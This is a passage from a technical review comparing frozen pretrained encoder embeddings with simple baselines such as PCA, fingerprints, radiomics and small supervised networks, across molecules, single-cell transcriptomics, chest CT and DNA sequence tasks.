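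| Fingerprint + 64 numbers from the pretrained encoder | 0.831 | 0.811 |
| Fingerprint + 32 numbers from an untrained encoder | 0.836 | 0.800 |

Adding 32 numbers from the pretrained encoder raised the test AUC by 0.027, with a 95% interval from 0.003 to 0.054. Adding numbers from the untrained encoder didn't help, so the gain came from pretraining and not from the extra columns. Using 64 numbers removed most of the gain, as one would expect if the additional ones were mainly noise.

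On the validation molecules, the combination was hardly better than the fingerprint alone. The likely reason is that the embedding transfers better to new scaffolds. When both vectors had 128 numbers, the fingerprint's AUC fell from 0.799 on the validation set to 0.759 on the test set, while the embedding's rose slightly from 0.782 to 0.788. A fingerprint position for a rare group of atoms is useless if that group never occurs in the new molecules, whereas general properties such as size or polarity still apply.

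These results all come from one dataset and one scaffold split, and Kulczykowski and Łabędzki's other experiment shows that a gain on one split can shrink when more are added. On a set of 39,312 compounds tested as antibiotics, fine-tuning the pretrained encoder beat training from scratch by 0.041 in the area under the precision–recall curve, with a p-value of 0.010. They then repeated the comparison on four more scaffold splits. Training from scratch did better on two of them, and the pooled gain from fine-tuning over all five was 0.013, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.032. The gain from combining features has a similar p-value (0.014) and has not yet been tested on more splits.

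## Single cells: how the number of labels changes the winner

For single cells, the best method depends on how many cells are labelled, whereas in the tests on molecules, fingerprints beat frozen embeddings at every training size from ten labels to a thousand. Without labels, principal component analysis (PCA) does as well as nearly every pretrained encoder. With one labelled cell per type, many encoders beat a simple baseline, but with five per type, most of that advantage disappears.

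### Gene expression data and the standard pipeline

To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies in each cell for about 20,000 genes. The method captures only part of the RNA, so most counts are zero and many of the others are tiny. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2026) found that about two thirds of the non-zero counts in four tissue datasets were counts of a single molecule.

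Two samples of the same tissue can also give different counts because laboratories used different chemistry, equipment or storage. Biologists call these technical differences *batch effects*. If batch effects are larger than the differences between cell types, cells group by laboratory instead of by type.

The standard pipeline first corrects for *sequencing depth*, which varies between cells and can be measured by the total number of molecules counted in each. It scales each cell's counts to the same total, often 10,000, and takes log(1 + count). A gene counted twice becomes log(1 + 4) = 1.61 in a cell with 5,000 molecules and log(1 + 1) = 0.69 in a cell with 20,000. The pipeline also keeps only the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells, the *highly variable genes*, and PCA then reduces these to 50 numbers per cell. None of this needs labels, but unlike a frozen encoder, the pipeline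 adapts to each dataset because it uses the cells being analysed to choose the genes and compute the PCA directions.

### How the encoders learn

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained to fill in missing genes. Geneformer's input is a list of the genes detected in a cell, ranked by each gene's expression divided by its typical level across the pretraining data, as its developers describe in *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026). A gene at 4 with a typical level of 1 therefore ranks above a gene at 50 with a typical level of 50. Without this division, the genes that every cell uses heavily would fill the top of every list. Training hides 15% of the genes, and the network predicts which gene belongs in each gap. A cell's embedding is the average of its gene vectors. The original Geneformer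 has 10 million weights and learned from about 27 million human cells, while the largest new version has 316 million weights and learned from 104 million.

scGPT's input also includes how strongly the cell expresses each gene, as one of 50 bins. For each gene, the network adds a vector for the gene's identity to a vector for its bin. It predicts hidden bins twice, first from the visible genes alone and then with the help of a vector of 512 numbers that summarises the cell. This summary vector is the cell's embedding, so the pretraining loss acts on it directly, which is not true of Geneformer's average. The main version learned from 33 million human cells.

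SCimilarity is a simpler feed-forward network with 31 million weights. Its developers trained it with cell-type labels so that similar cells get similar embeddings. Its embeddings therefore depend on many existing labels, even when it is used without new ones.

### Gene selection against scGPT and Geneformer

Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, compared the raw embeddings of Geneformer and scGPT with three baselines on five human datasets. One dataset came from the pancreas, two from blood, one from immune cells in many tissues, and one from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of many organs. The simplest baseline was the 2,000 highly variable genes, without PCA. The other two, scVI and Harmony, are popular methods for combining batches. scVI trains a small neural network on the dataset, and Harmony adjusts PCA coordinates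 so that the batches mix.

The main score averages three measures of how well the embeddings separate known cell types. The *silhouette* compares a cell's average distance a to its own type with its average distance b to the nearest other type:

(b − a) / max(a, b).

A cell scores 0.5 if it is twice as far from the nearest other type as from its own. The other two measures compare groups found by a clustering algorithm with the known types. One, the *adjusted Rand index* (ARI), is based on whether pairs of cells of the same type are placed in the same group. It averages 0 for random groups and is 1 for a perfect match.

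Selecting variable genes did better overall than either model on every measure. scGPT came first on one of the blood datasets, but scVI and Harmony beat it on the other four. Pretraining helped, since three versions of scGPT trained on different sets of cells all had a higher median score than scGPT with random weights. But more data did not always help. The version trained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than one trained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, even on other tissues.

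Two of the five datasets were part of scGPT's pretraining data, yet scGPT was not consistently better at separating cell types on them. This agrees with the result for molecules, where overlap between pretraining and evaluation data mattered little if the pretraining did not use labels. But scGPT mixed batches better than scVI and Harmony only on these two datasets, so overlap may have helped with that.

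scVI and Harmony have an obvious advantage in this comparison, because both train on the target dataset and use its batch labels. Kedzierska and colleagues reply that this reflects practice, since a laboratory can more easily train a small model than fine-tune a large one. That is a good answer for a biologist choosing a method, but a weaker one for judging what pretraining has learned. The comparison with variable genes is fairer because it involves no training and no batch labels, and both models lost that one too.

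### Had the models learned to fill in genes?

Kedzierska and colleagues considered two explanations for these results. Filling in missing genes may be a poor way to learn cell embeddings, or the models may never have learned to fill them in well. To find out, they gave the models cells with no genes hidden and checked how well the outputs matched the inputs.

Without its cell embedding, scGPT predicted roughly the average bin whatever the true value was. Its error was larger than that of always predicting the mean, and adding the cell embedding improved its predictions only slightly. Geneformer's predicted gene order had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true order, and it sometimes predicted genes that were not in the input.

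This suggests that the models had learned the task poorly, but part of scGPT's task is impossible. Its binning method randomly spreads genes with equal counts over several bins, and most genes in a typical cell are tied at one molecule. According to Zhang and colleagues, this random tie-breaking accounts for 42% of the error of a baseline that predicts each gene's average. No model can avoid that error, so even a good one would beat the baseline by less than one might expect.

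Another test of Geneformer was closer to its training task. A partly trained version had to identify the hidden 15% of genes in new cells, and it did clearly better than a baseline that always names the most common gene at each rank. But the baseline was hardly ever right, so it was easy to beat.

A model can also learn the task well without producing a good embedding. Zhang and colleagues trained a similar transformer from scratch and approximated its predictions with a fixed adjustment for each gene and three numbers for each cell. This formula explained 80% of the variance in how the transformer's predictions differed from the dataset averages. The most important of the three numbers tracked sequencing depth, which carries little information about cell type. In scGPT itself, cell type mattered more than depth, which may be why its embeddings are still useful.

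### From no labels to full training

*A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 encoders with simple baselines on more than 50 datasets. The table shows how the results change with the number of labels.

| Labels | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None, 13 single-cell datasets | PCA | PCA second overall, behind SCimilarity |
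| None, 25 spatial samples | PCA | No encoder beats PCA |
| One cell per type, 6 datasets | Log expression | Baseline accuracy 0.54, many encoders ahead |
| Five cells per type, 6 datasets | Log expression | Baseline accuracy 0.88, a few encoders slightly ahead |
| Full training set, 6 datasets | PCA | Nearly all methods at about 98% |

On a stomach dataset with 20 cell types, for example, PCA had an ARI of 0.65 without labels, compared with 0.68 for SCimilarity and about 0.57 for the next-best encoders. SCimilarity, the only encoder to beat PCA overall, was trained with cell-type labels, which suggests that its training target mattered more than its architecture.

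For the tests with one and five labelled cells per type, Hou and colleagues drew five cell types at random, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. They averaged the embeddings of each type's labelled cells to get a *prototype*, then assigned each remaining cell to the prototype with the highest cosine similarity. They repeated this 20 times.

Four extra labelled cells can help the baseline so much because they make it less likely to miss an informative gene. Suppose a gene is active in only one cell type, but sequencing detects it in just 40% of those cells. With one labelled cell, there is a 60% chance that the gene goes undetected and is missing from the prototype. With five, the chance falls to 0.6⁵, or about 8%. An encoder pretrained on millions of cells can partly make up for a missing gene because it has learned which other genes tend to occur with it. This helps less when the prototype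 averages several cells, since fewer genes are missing.

The least squares example at the start of the report had a similar crossover, but here the baselines also changed with the number of labels. In the tests with few labels, Hou and colleagues used all 2,000 or more gene values instead of PCA, because one or five cells per type are too few to fit PCA. But a laboratory with five labelled cells usually has thousands of unlabelled ones, which it could use to fit PCA. The encoders' advantage with one label per type is therefore over raw expression, and it might have been smaller over PCA.

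Even with five labels, most encoders beat raw expression on eight tumour samples, where the task was to recognise regions such as normal tissue or immune infiltration. Raw expression did better on stages of the cell cycle, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.84 for the best encoder. The cell cycle is a gradual process, and pretraining that pulls similar cells together may blur the small differences between its stages.

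With full training sets, the PCA baseline came second overall, and most methods made mistakes on the same few cell types, whose labels may be uncertain. Hou and colleagues call this setting fine-tuning, but they kept several encoders, including SCimilarity, frozen and trained only a small neural network on top. They used the same network with PCA, so for these encoders the result directly compares frozen features with PCA.

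An encoder's rank on one of these tests is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on the others. Without labels, scGPT had no consistent advantage over PCA. With one labelled cell per type, it beat raw expression, and after full training it was practically tied with PCA. The ranking can also depend on the task. GenePT-w, which builds its embeddings from text descriptions of genes, was among the worst encoders for clustering but among the best for predicting the effect of altering two genes at once. On that prediction task, however, no encoder had a lower error than adding up the effects of the two single changes.

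### Harder cell types and other species

When accuracy is already 98%, a better encoder can raise it only slightly. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) used a harder test with many labels. They classified cells from 26 human tissues and scored each method by *macro F1*, which combines precision and recall for each cell type and gives rare types the same weight as common ones.

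The paper's pipeline ranks the genes within each cell, keeps 22,000 of them and uses PCA to reduce these to 220 numbers. A logistic regression on those numbers scored 0.887. Frozen embeddings from TranscriptFormer, a large transformer, scored 0.911 with the same kind of classifier and the same training cells. Most of the gap came from a few cell types that are hard to tell apart. Despite the paper's title, the frozen encoder won this test, though by a margin that many users would not notice.

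The simple method scored highest when the training and test cells came from different species. Across eight mammals, it averaged 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer and 0.515 for TranscriptFormer. But part of its lead may come from its readout. It compared each cell with the average profile of each cell type, while the embeddings went into a logistic regression, which can rely on details that hold only in the training species. Giving the embeddings the same averaging readout would test this.

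Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues report a clearer advantage for frozen features. Embeddings from their largest Geneformer separated 159 combinations of tissue and cell type better than highly variable genes did. Smaller versions did worse, so size evidently helps, and Kedzierska and colleagues had tested the original version, which has 10 million weights. However, the test cells came from a public collection that also supplied pretraining data, and Hou and colleagues found no consistent advantage over PCA with a Geneformer as large as Chen and Venkatesh's largest.

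### Eleven encoders and eight tasks

*Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) assessed 11 encoders on 8 tasks and 29 datasets. Its results for batch effects agree with those of Kedzierska and colleagues. Harmony and ResPAN, both made to correct batch effects, beat all the encoders when the encoders had no further training. Even with its default settings, which allow some training, scGPT beat Harmony on only 2 of 11 datasets.

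The readout made a large difference in naming cell types. SCimilarity was among the three most accurate encoders with a logistic regression on its frozen embeddings, but it did poorly with its default method, a kNN readout on a reference collection. Liu and colleagues suggest that this collection divides cells into too many subtypes and that its cells all come from one family of sequencing machines.

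On average, scGPT and Geneformer identified cell types more accurately when fine-tuned than when used as frozen embeddings. Freezing all of a model's pretrained layers was sometimes worse than training the same network from scratch. For scGPT, accuracy was highest with the first five of its 12 layers frozen, although the differences between settings were small.

Liu and colleagues ranked scGPT, Geneformer and CellFM highest overall, counting ease of use as well as performance. In the evaluation by Hou and colleagues, CellFM was one of the weakest encoders, with 81% accuracy after full training. They had found faults in its released code and weights, and used only its encoder. Two careful evaluations from the same year can give different results for a model because they cover different parts of it and use different criteria.

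### Cancer patients as the unit of prediction

Tasks that predict something about a patient have only one label per patient, however many cells are measured. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Models for Predicting Cancer Outcomes* (Elmarakeby, Roman and colleagues, 2025) compared nine encoders with three baselines on such tasks, including telling two subtypes of breast cancer apart and recognising whether a patient had already received a treatment. The datasets typically had a few tens of patients or fewer.

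The researchers first clustered about 41,000 cells from 31 tumours without labels. Clusters from a version of scGPT with extra training on cancer cells matched the known cell types best, and those from highly variable genes matched worst. For the patient tasks, the researchers averaged the vectors of each patient's cells and trained a random forest on the averages. Highly variable genes had the highest mean area under the precision–recall curve on these tasks, at 0.90, against 0.89 for the cancer version of scGPT. The scores varied by more than 0.1 between tasks, so the two are practically tied.

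So few labels need not favour the encoders, because averaging over a patient's cells removes much of the noise that made a single labelled cell such a poor guide. A gene detected in 40% of the cells, for example, gets an average that reflects that fraction. Noise within each example can therefore matter as much as the number of labels.

PCA scored only 0.75 on the patient tasks. It keeps the directions in which cells vary most, which may not be the ones that differ between patients. A random forest may also work better with single genes than with combinations of them. Fine-tuning the original Geneformer made no significant difference, as expected with so few patients.

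### Why a new measuring technology breaks transfer

Spatial transcriptomics measures where genes are expressed in a slice of tissue. The Visium platform combines RNA from several cells in each spot, while MERFISH separates individual cells but measures only a few hundred chosen genes. Without labels, none of the 13 encoders Hou and colleagues tested beat PCA on such data. On Visium samples of human brain, PCA's lead was tiny and all the scores were low (an ARI of 0.19 against 0.18 for the next best). PCA was more useful on a breast cancer sample from an older platform, where it alone separated invasive cancer from cancer that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. SCimilarity, the winner on ordinary single-cell data, did much worse on the Visium samples.

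The main reason is probably that the embeddings depend heavily on which genes the machine detects. Zhang and colleagues replaced the expression values of all detected genes with one constant, which left only the list of detected genes, and trained new readouts. For scGPT and another encoder, scFoundation, this kept 98% to 101% of the benefit for naming cell types, whether the readout had two labelled cells per type or all of them.

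A new technology changes the list of genes in the input even if the cells are the same. Geneformer's input leaves out undetected genes, so a gene that MERFISH did not measure looks the same as a gene that the cell does not use. The encoder learned what missing genes mean from data in which nearly every gene could be detected. PCA avoids this problem because it computes its directions from the new data, using only the genes that the new technology measures.

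Changes smaller than a move to spatial data can also disrupt frozen embeddings. In the pancreas dataset of Kedzierska and colleagues, Geneformer and scGPT could combine experiments that used the same technique, but generally not those that used different ones. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues measured the same samples from whole cells and from cell nuclei alone, which yield fewer detected genes. Geneformer's vectors for individual genes stayed much the same, but its cell embeddings shifted. After they fine-tuned the model to recognise cell types in the whole-cell data, the nuclei also grouped mainly by type. The nuclei data therefore contained enough information about cell type, but the frozen model's embeddings did not show it clearly.

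Pretraining on spatial data has given mixed results so far. Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, compared six encoders, several of them pretrained on spatial data. Novae, which learns from groups of neighbouring cells, did best on one of two measures of agreement with the labelled regions of a breast tumour. A version of scGPT with additional spatial training had the highest ARI on two of three ordinary single-cell datasets but on none of the three spatial ones.

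## Chest CT scans: what a single vector per scan leaves out

Averaging over a cancer patient's cells did little harm because the useful signal was spread over many of them. In a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, the signal may be one nodule a few millimetres wide. Frozen encoders that produce one vector per scan recognise large or bright abnormalities fairly well and small, faint ones badly. Much of the detail missing from that single vector is still in the encoders' patch vectors, but probably not all of it.

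### Averaging over 1,000 patches

Suppose an encoder divides a scan into 1,000 patches and a lesion fills one of them. One number in each patch vector responds to lesions, and it is 10 higher in that patch than in normal tissue. Averaging the patch vectors into one reduces the difference between this scan and a normal one to only 10/1,000 = 0.01.

Variation in the other tissue shrinks much less. If the number varies between patches with a standard deviation of 1, and the patches are independent, the average varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.032, about three times the lesion's effect. But patches are not independent. Age, emphysema or scanner settings can shift the number across the whole lung, and averaging does not reduce such a shift. A shift with a standard deviation of 0.5 is 50 times as large as the lesion's effect.

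If the values are normally distributed, a predictor that uses only this average has an AUC of 0.506, barely better than chance, while one given the lesion's own patch would be almost perfect. The loss is not always this severe, because real embeddings have hundreds of other numbers that a linear probe can use to subtract some of the shared variation.

### Ten encoders on three groups of patients

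*Big, Bright, or Invisible* (Chevli, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frozen encoders on 1,564 scans from the public CT-RATE dataset, 2,284 from RAD-ChestCT and 3,001 from a hospital whose scans were not in any encoder's training data. The labels came from radiologists' reports and covered 18 to 92 findings per group.

The readouts were kNN with five neighbours, a linear probe and, for the six encoders pretrained on scans with reports, zero-shot scoring with text prompts. For each finding, the text encoder embeds one sentence saying that the scan shows it and another saying that it does not. If z is the scan's vector and t⁺ and t⁻ are the vectors of the two sentences, the score is

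σ(cos(z, t⁺) − cos(z, t⁻)),

where σ is the logistic function.

No encoder was best with every readout. With kNN, FlexiCT, COLIPRI and Pillar-0 were the top three in all three groups. All three use small patches, 8 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) wide, and all three learned from reports, so it is hard to tell whether patch size or report training helped. With linear probes, the advantage of small patches largely disappeared, and VoxelFM, which learned from images alone, rose to become one of the top encoders. The number of labels also mattered, because Pillar-0 soon stopped improving as the training set grew.

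CT-SSG, a small encoder trained with abnormality labels, eventually overtook Pillar-0. It produces only 512 numbers per scan, but it stayed competitive in all three groups with both kNN and linear probes. *Structured Spectral Graph Representation Learning for Multi-label Abnormality Analysis*, by CT-SSG's developers (Di Piazza, Lazarus and colleagues, 2025), had also placed it slightly behind COLIPRI in AUC on CT-RATE and ahead of the CT encoders compared on RAD-ChestCT. SCimilarity, the best single-cell encoder without new labels, was also trained with labels. In both fields, training with labels seems to reduce the need for scale considerably, at least when the new task resembles the training task.

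COLIPRI's published "linear probe" scores come from a more flexible readout than the one Chevli and colleagues used. In *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding*, Wald, Hamamci and colleagues (2025) discarded the encoder's pooling step and trained a new one. They tried five kinds of pooling with four learning rates and kept the combination that did best on validation data. A logistic regression on a fixed vector is a harder test of the embedding.

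### Which findings are hard

Chevli and colleagues sorted the findings into six types. Every encoder recognised devices such as pacemakers easily and had the most trouble with focal lesions such as nodules and tumours. They measured how well the encoders agreed on this order with *Kendall's W*. If m encoders each rank n types by difficulty, and S is the sum of squared differences between the types' rank totals and the average total, then

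W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)].

W is 1 if all the encoders give the same order and close to 0 if their orders are unrelated. Here W was 0.89, which for ten encoders means an average rank correlation of 0.88 between any two. The type of finding therefore predicted accuracy much better than the choice of encoder did.

For individual findings, they used a measure called *skill*:

(AP − π) / (1 − π).

Here π is the share of scans with the finding, and AP is the average precision, a standard estimate of the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing gives a skill of about 0, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Skill was 0.26 for solid nodules, 0.05 for ground-glass nodules (which look like a faint haze), and 0.02 for part-solid nodules (which combine the two).

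Skill corrects for the score that guessing would get, but it still tends to be lower for rare findings. Suppose a model flags half of the scans with a finding and 5% of those without it, and ranks scans no better than chance within the flagged and unflagged groups. Its AUC is 0.725 however common the finding is, but its skill is 0.39 if 20% of scans have the finding and 0.05 if 1% do. Rarity could therefore explain part of the difference between nodule types.

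AUC does not have this problem, and Chevli and colleagues used it to compare pairs of findings in the same organ. Findings that contrasted more with the surrounding tissue, such as fluid around the lung compared with a thickened lining, had an AUC 0.18 higher on average. Findings that covered a larger area, such as widespread haze compared with a small patch, had an AUC 0.16 higher. The difference was in the expected direction for all seven pairs and for 68 of the 70 combinations of pair and encoder.

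Label errors could exaggerate these differences. Chevli and colleagues consider that unlikely because the order of difficulty was the same in every group of patients, even though each group's labels were extracted by a different method. But all three methods started from radiologists' reports. If radiologists more often leave out small, faint findings, the labels for those findings will be less reliable in every group.

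### Is the information missing or out of reach?

All the readouts in the benchmark started from one vector per scan, so low scores could come from the pooling or from the encoder itself. The foveated probes of Michalkiewicz and colleagues separate the two by keeping the encoder fixed and changing only the readout. Their learned readout gives patch i, with vector xᵢ, the weight

αᵢ = exp(qᵀx̃ᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qᵀx̃ⱼ/√d),

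where x̃ᵢ is a normalised copy of xᵢ, d is its length and q is a vector learned from the task labels. The result is the weighted sum Σ αᵢxᵢ. If the lesion's patch in the example above gets half of the total weight, its effect on the result is 5 instead of 0.01.

This learned weighting succeeded on the cluttered synthetic images, where averaged vectors did little better than guessing. Michalkiewicz and colleagues also computed the ratio of how much the vector varied when they changed the irrelevant objects (distractors) to how much it moved when they changed the target, using squared distances for both. For averaged vectors, the ratio was 7 with 10–19 distractors and 15 with 40 or more. For the learned weighting, it stayed near 0.3. With no distractors, even the averaged vectors gave nearly perfect accuracy, so the frozen encoder did represent the target. The same pattern held for two other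 encoders and for linear probes.

Pooling has a similar effect in CT. *DINOv3-MIL* (Vishalakshi M, Sharma and Pramod Kumar P, 2026) used frozen DINOv3 features to detect cysts and tumours in scans of single kidneys, with 55,296 patch vectors per kidney. For cysts, a linear probe on averaged class tokens had an AUC of 0.55, while a learned weighting of the patch vectors reached 0.80. The gain for tumours was smaller, from 0.67 to 0.74, and uncertain because the test set had only 97 kidneys. Access to the patch vectors was not enough by itself, since a readout that compared them with learned examples had an AUC of only 0.51 for cysts.

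If the location is known, the readout does not have to search the whole scan, and Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, recovered small lesions on chest radiographs this way. Ding, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *FD-AA*, applied the idea to seven abdominal targets, such as the liver and kidneys, that are partly visible in chest CT. A separate program outlines each organ, and the readout combines the 5% of its patches with the highest scores with a *generalised mean* over all M of them:

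(Σ hᵢᵖ / M)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and larger values of p give more weight to large numbers. If 999 patches have the value 1 and one has the value 10, the ordinary average is 1.009, but with p = 3 the result is 1.26. Ding and colleagues start with p = 3 and let it adjust during training. The table shows their AUC on CT-RATE for four frozen encoders.

| Frozen encoder | One vector per scan | Pooling within organs | Pooling within organs + raw intensities |
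|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar-0 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.798 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.731 |
| MedicalNet | 0.682 | 0.710 | 0.749 |
| CT-CLIP | 0.645 | 0.668 | 0.740 |

The last column adds brightness measurements taken directly from the scan. They hardly helped Pillar-0 but raised CT-CLIP's AUC by 0.072, so CT-CLIP's patch vectors probably lack some of this information or hold it in a form that is hard to use. Some of the gain may come from extra training labels, because the part of the readout that handles brightness also learned from reports of unusually dense or faint tissue.

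### Why an encoder may never learn small lesions

Many encoders learn by predicting the features of hidden regions from the visible ones. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *JECT*, explain why this gives them little reason to represent a nodule. Suppose that, judging by the surrounding tissue, a hidden region contains a lesion with probability π. If μ_F and μ_N are the average features with and without the lesion, the prediction with the lowest squared error is

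πμ_F + (1 − π)μ_N.

With π = 0.02, the best prediction is 98% normal tissue. The remaining error is large when a lesion is present, but if the surroundings contain no clue to the lesion, no change to the encoder can reduce that error, so it provides no consistent training signal.

In *The Predictability Bias of Joint-Embedding Predictive Learning in Medical Imaging*, Drexel, Kainz and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in an encoder pretrained on 113,611 scans. They fitted linear probes to the true features of hidden regions and to the predicted ones. The probes' skill at recognising disease fell from 0.388 with the true features to 0.271 with the predicted ones, while their skill at recognising anatomy fell only from 0.921 to 0.873. These figures describe the predictor, which users discard after pretraining, so they don't prove that the encoder lost information about lesions.

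Ko and colleagues tested the encoder more directly by pretraining the same network in several ways and using a probe on its local features to tell lesions from other tissue. Pretraining on images alone gave an AUC of 0.886. Also giving the predictor the radiology report hardly changed this (0.892), because the predictor could get information about the lesion from the report. When the encoder also had to predict the report from the scan, the AUC rose to 0.959. For findings under 14 mm, this added task raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.882. Since the probe already used local features, pooling over the scan can't explain these gains.

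A good score for a whole scan doesn't show that the probe uses the lesion either. Drexel and colleagues removed the vectors for all patches that contained the disease before applying seven scan-level probes. For four of the probes, the score's distance from the decision threshold fell by at most 0.45%. Averaging may have diluted the diseased patches, or the encoder may have copied information about them into other patches. The probes may also rely on other signs that often accompany the disease.

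### Kidney lesions before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change what the patch vectors contain, and a kidney study seems to show a very large benefit. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (Liang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) classified each kidney as normal or abnormal, using 2,619 scans from 788 patients. The encoder, SuPreM, had been trained to outline organs in abdominal CT. Linear probes on averaged features from its five stages reached an AUC of 0.605 at best, compared with 0.544 for the same network with random weights. The fine-tuned network reached 0.840.

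But the fine-tuned network also received a mask, an extra input in which another program had outlined the kidneys, cysts and tumours. An outlined cyst nearly gives away the answer, even though the outlines contain errors. Without the mask, fine-tuning gave an average AUC of about 0.71 on scans cropped to the kidneys and 0.63 on whole scans. The probe's 0.605 should be compared with whichever result used the same kind of input, so fine-tuning itself adds about 0.11 if the probe used cropped scans or 0.02 if it used whole scans, rather than 0.235.

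Both set-ups averaged over all positions before predicting, so pooling alone can't explain the difference. Fine-tuning can adapt the encoder to the pooling, whereas a frozen encoder stays as it is. For example, fine-tuning can make one number in the patch vectors very large at a lesion and near zero elsewhere, so that the lesion is still detectable in the average. It can also train the encoder to record whether a lesion is on the left or right, which averaging would otherwise hide.

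### Radiomics on lung tumours

*Radiomics* uses fixed rules to measure the shape, brightness and texture of a region that someone has already marked, so it doesn't have to search the whole scan. Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026), in *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, compared 105 such measurements with frozen features from DINOv3 and two encoders made for medical scans, Curia and Curia-2. They trained readouts on 338 lung cancer patients and tested them on 84 others from the same collection and up to 211 from another. Each combination's score was the lower of its AUCs on the two test sets, which penalises methods that work on only one of them.

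Neukirch and colleagues averaged each encoder's patch vectors over the tumour, the lungs or the whole image. The radiomics features always came from the tumour. The table shows four of the better combinations, including the one they recommend as a default (Curia).

| Features and readout | Region | Tumour stage | Two-year survival | Tumour type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curia, boosted trees | Tumour | 0.668 | 0.543 | 0.582 |
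| 3D radiomics, TabPFN | Tumour | 0.686 | 0.587 | 0.538 |
| 2D radiomics, random forest | Tumour | 0.622 | 0.546 | 0.580 |
| Curia-2, logistic regression | Lungs | 0.535 | 0.616 | 0.576 |

TabPFN is a pretrained network for tables of data. Neukirch and colleagues chose the Curia combination because it had the best average rank across the three tasks, but 3D radiomics had a slightly higher average AUC (0.604 against 0.598). The two are practically tied, and neither predicts survival or tumour type well. The survival results are especially uncertain because only 63 patients in the outside group had a known outcome.

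The best results also show no general winner. Radiomics led on tumour stage, with 0.722, and Curia led on tumour type, with 0.632. Comparing maximum scores gives the encoders somewhat of an advantage, since there were many more encoder combinations to choose from, while comparing medians favours radiomics because the encoders' medians include runs without a tumour outline.

Radiomics did best at telling large tumours from small ones, but that result means little because the researchers calculated the labels from the same outlines that radiomics measures. The restoration study in Brazil similarly calculated its target from AlphaEarth vectors.

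For tumour stage, changing only the region moved the AUC by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.09 for changing the features. The encoders can work without a tumour outline, which saves expert time. Curia-2 did well on survival when it averaged over the lungs, but its AUC for tumour stage was only 0.535. Stage depends largely on the tumour's size and local spread, and an average over both lungs hides most of that.

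## DNA sequences: frozen models against a small network trained from scratch

In genomics, the value of pretraining itself is in dispute. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, trained small networks from scratch on 18 DNA tasks and reached an average score of 0.761, against 0.725 for the best of ten pretrained models. Other teams had fine-tuned those models for each task, so freezing can't explain their lower score. But nearly all of the small networks' lead comes from one kind of task, and a newer pretrained model has since closed much of the gap on those tasks.

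### What DNA models learn to predict

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs, written with the letters A, C, G and T. According to *DART-Eval*, about 1.5% of it codes for proteins, and an estimated 5% to 20% controls when genes are active.

Most DNA models learn as language models do, by predicting hidden or upcoming pieces of a sequence from the rest, whether those pieces are single bases, groups of six or chunks of varying length. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that the surrounding bases give too little information about a missing one for this to work well, so the models' predictions are uncertain and differ from one model to the next. A choice among four equally likely bases has an entropy of 2 bits. If A and T each make up 30% of a genome and C and G 20% each, the entropy is still 1.97 bits. If the surrounding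 bases lower it only slightly more, a network can come close to the best possible loss while learning little biology.

The downstream tasks usually involve classifying sequences of a few hundred bases. Some concern regulatory elements. A *promoter* lies near the start of a gene, where the cell begins copying it into RNA, and an *enhancer* raises the activity of a gene that may be far away. Others concern *splice sites*, the boundaries where the cell cuts unneeded stretches out of the RNA copy. The largest group concerns *histone marks*, chemical tags on the proteins that DNA wraps around. These tags affect whether nearby genes are active.

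### A network designed by search

A convolutional layer slides small filters along the sequence. Each filter covers k positions (its *kernel size*) spaced d apart (its *dilation rate*), so it spans (k − 1)d + 1 bases. With k = 7, a filter spans 7 bases if d = 1 and can match a short motif. If d = 7, it spans 43 and can relate bases that are further apart.

The best sizes and spacings depend on the task, so Xu and colleagues let an algorithm choose them. They started with two standard convolutional networks, Wide ResNet and UNet. For each layer, the search trains many combinations of k and d together inside one network and keeps the most useful one. The search takes less time than training the final network once. A second algorithm then tries 200 training settings, such as the learning rate, and drops the weaker ones early. The chosen network is trained for up to 200 epochs on the target task,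 and validation data are used to choose between the two designs. When the researchers repeated the search with 15 random seeds on three datasets, the designs clustered by task, so the search's choices evidently depended on the data.

The 18 tasks come from the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark, named after a family of DNA models. Each has between about 5,500 and 53,000 training sequences. The score for enhancers and histone marks is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). With TP and TN for true positives and negatives, and FP and FN for false ones, it is

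(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

It is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. If the classes are the same size and errors are equally common in both, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 80% accuracy gives 0.6. Promoter and splice tasks use F1 or accuracy. The table shows the average published score for each kind of task.

| Tasks | Searched network | Standard Wide ResNet | Caduceus-PH, pretrained | Nucleotide Transformer (500 million weights), pretrained |
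|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histone marks (10) | 0.694 | 0.663 | 0.635 | 0.573 |
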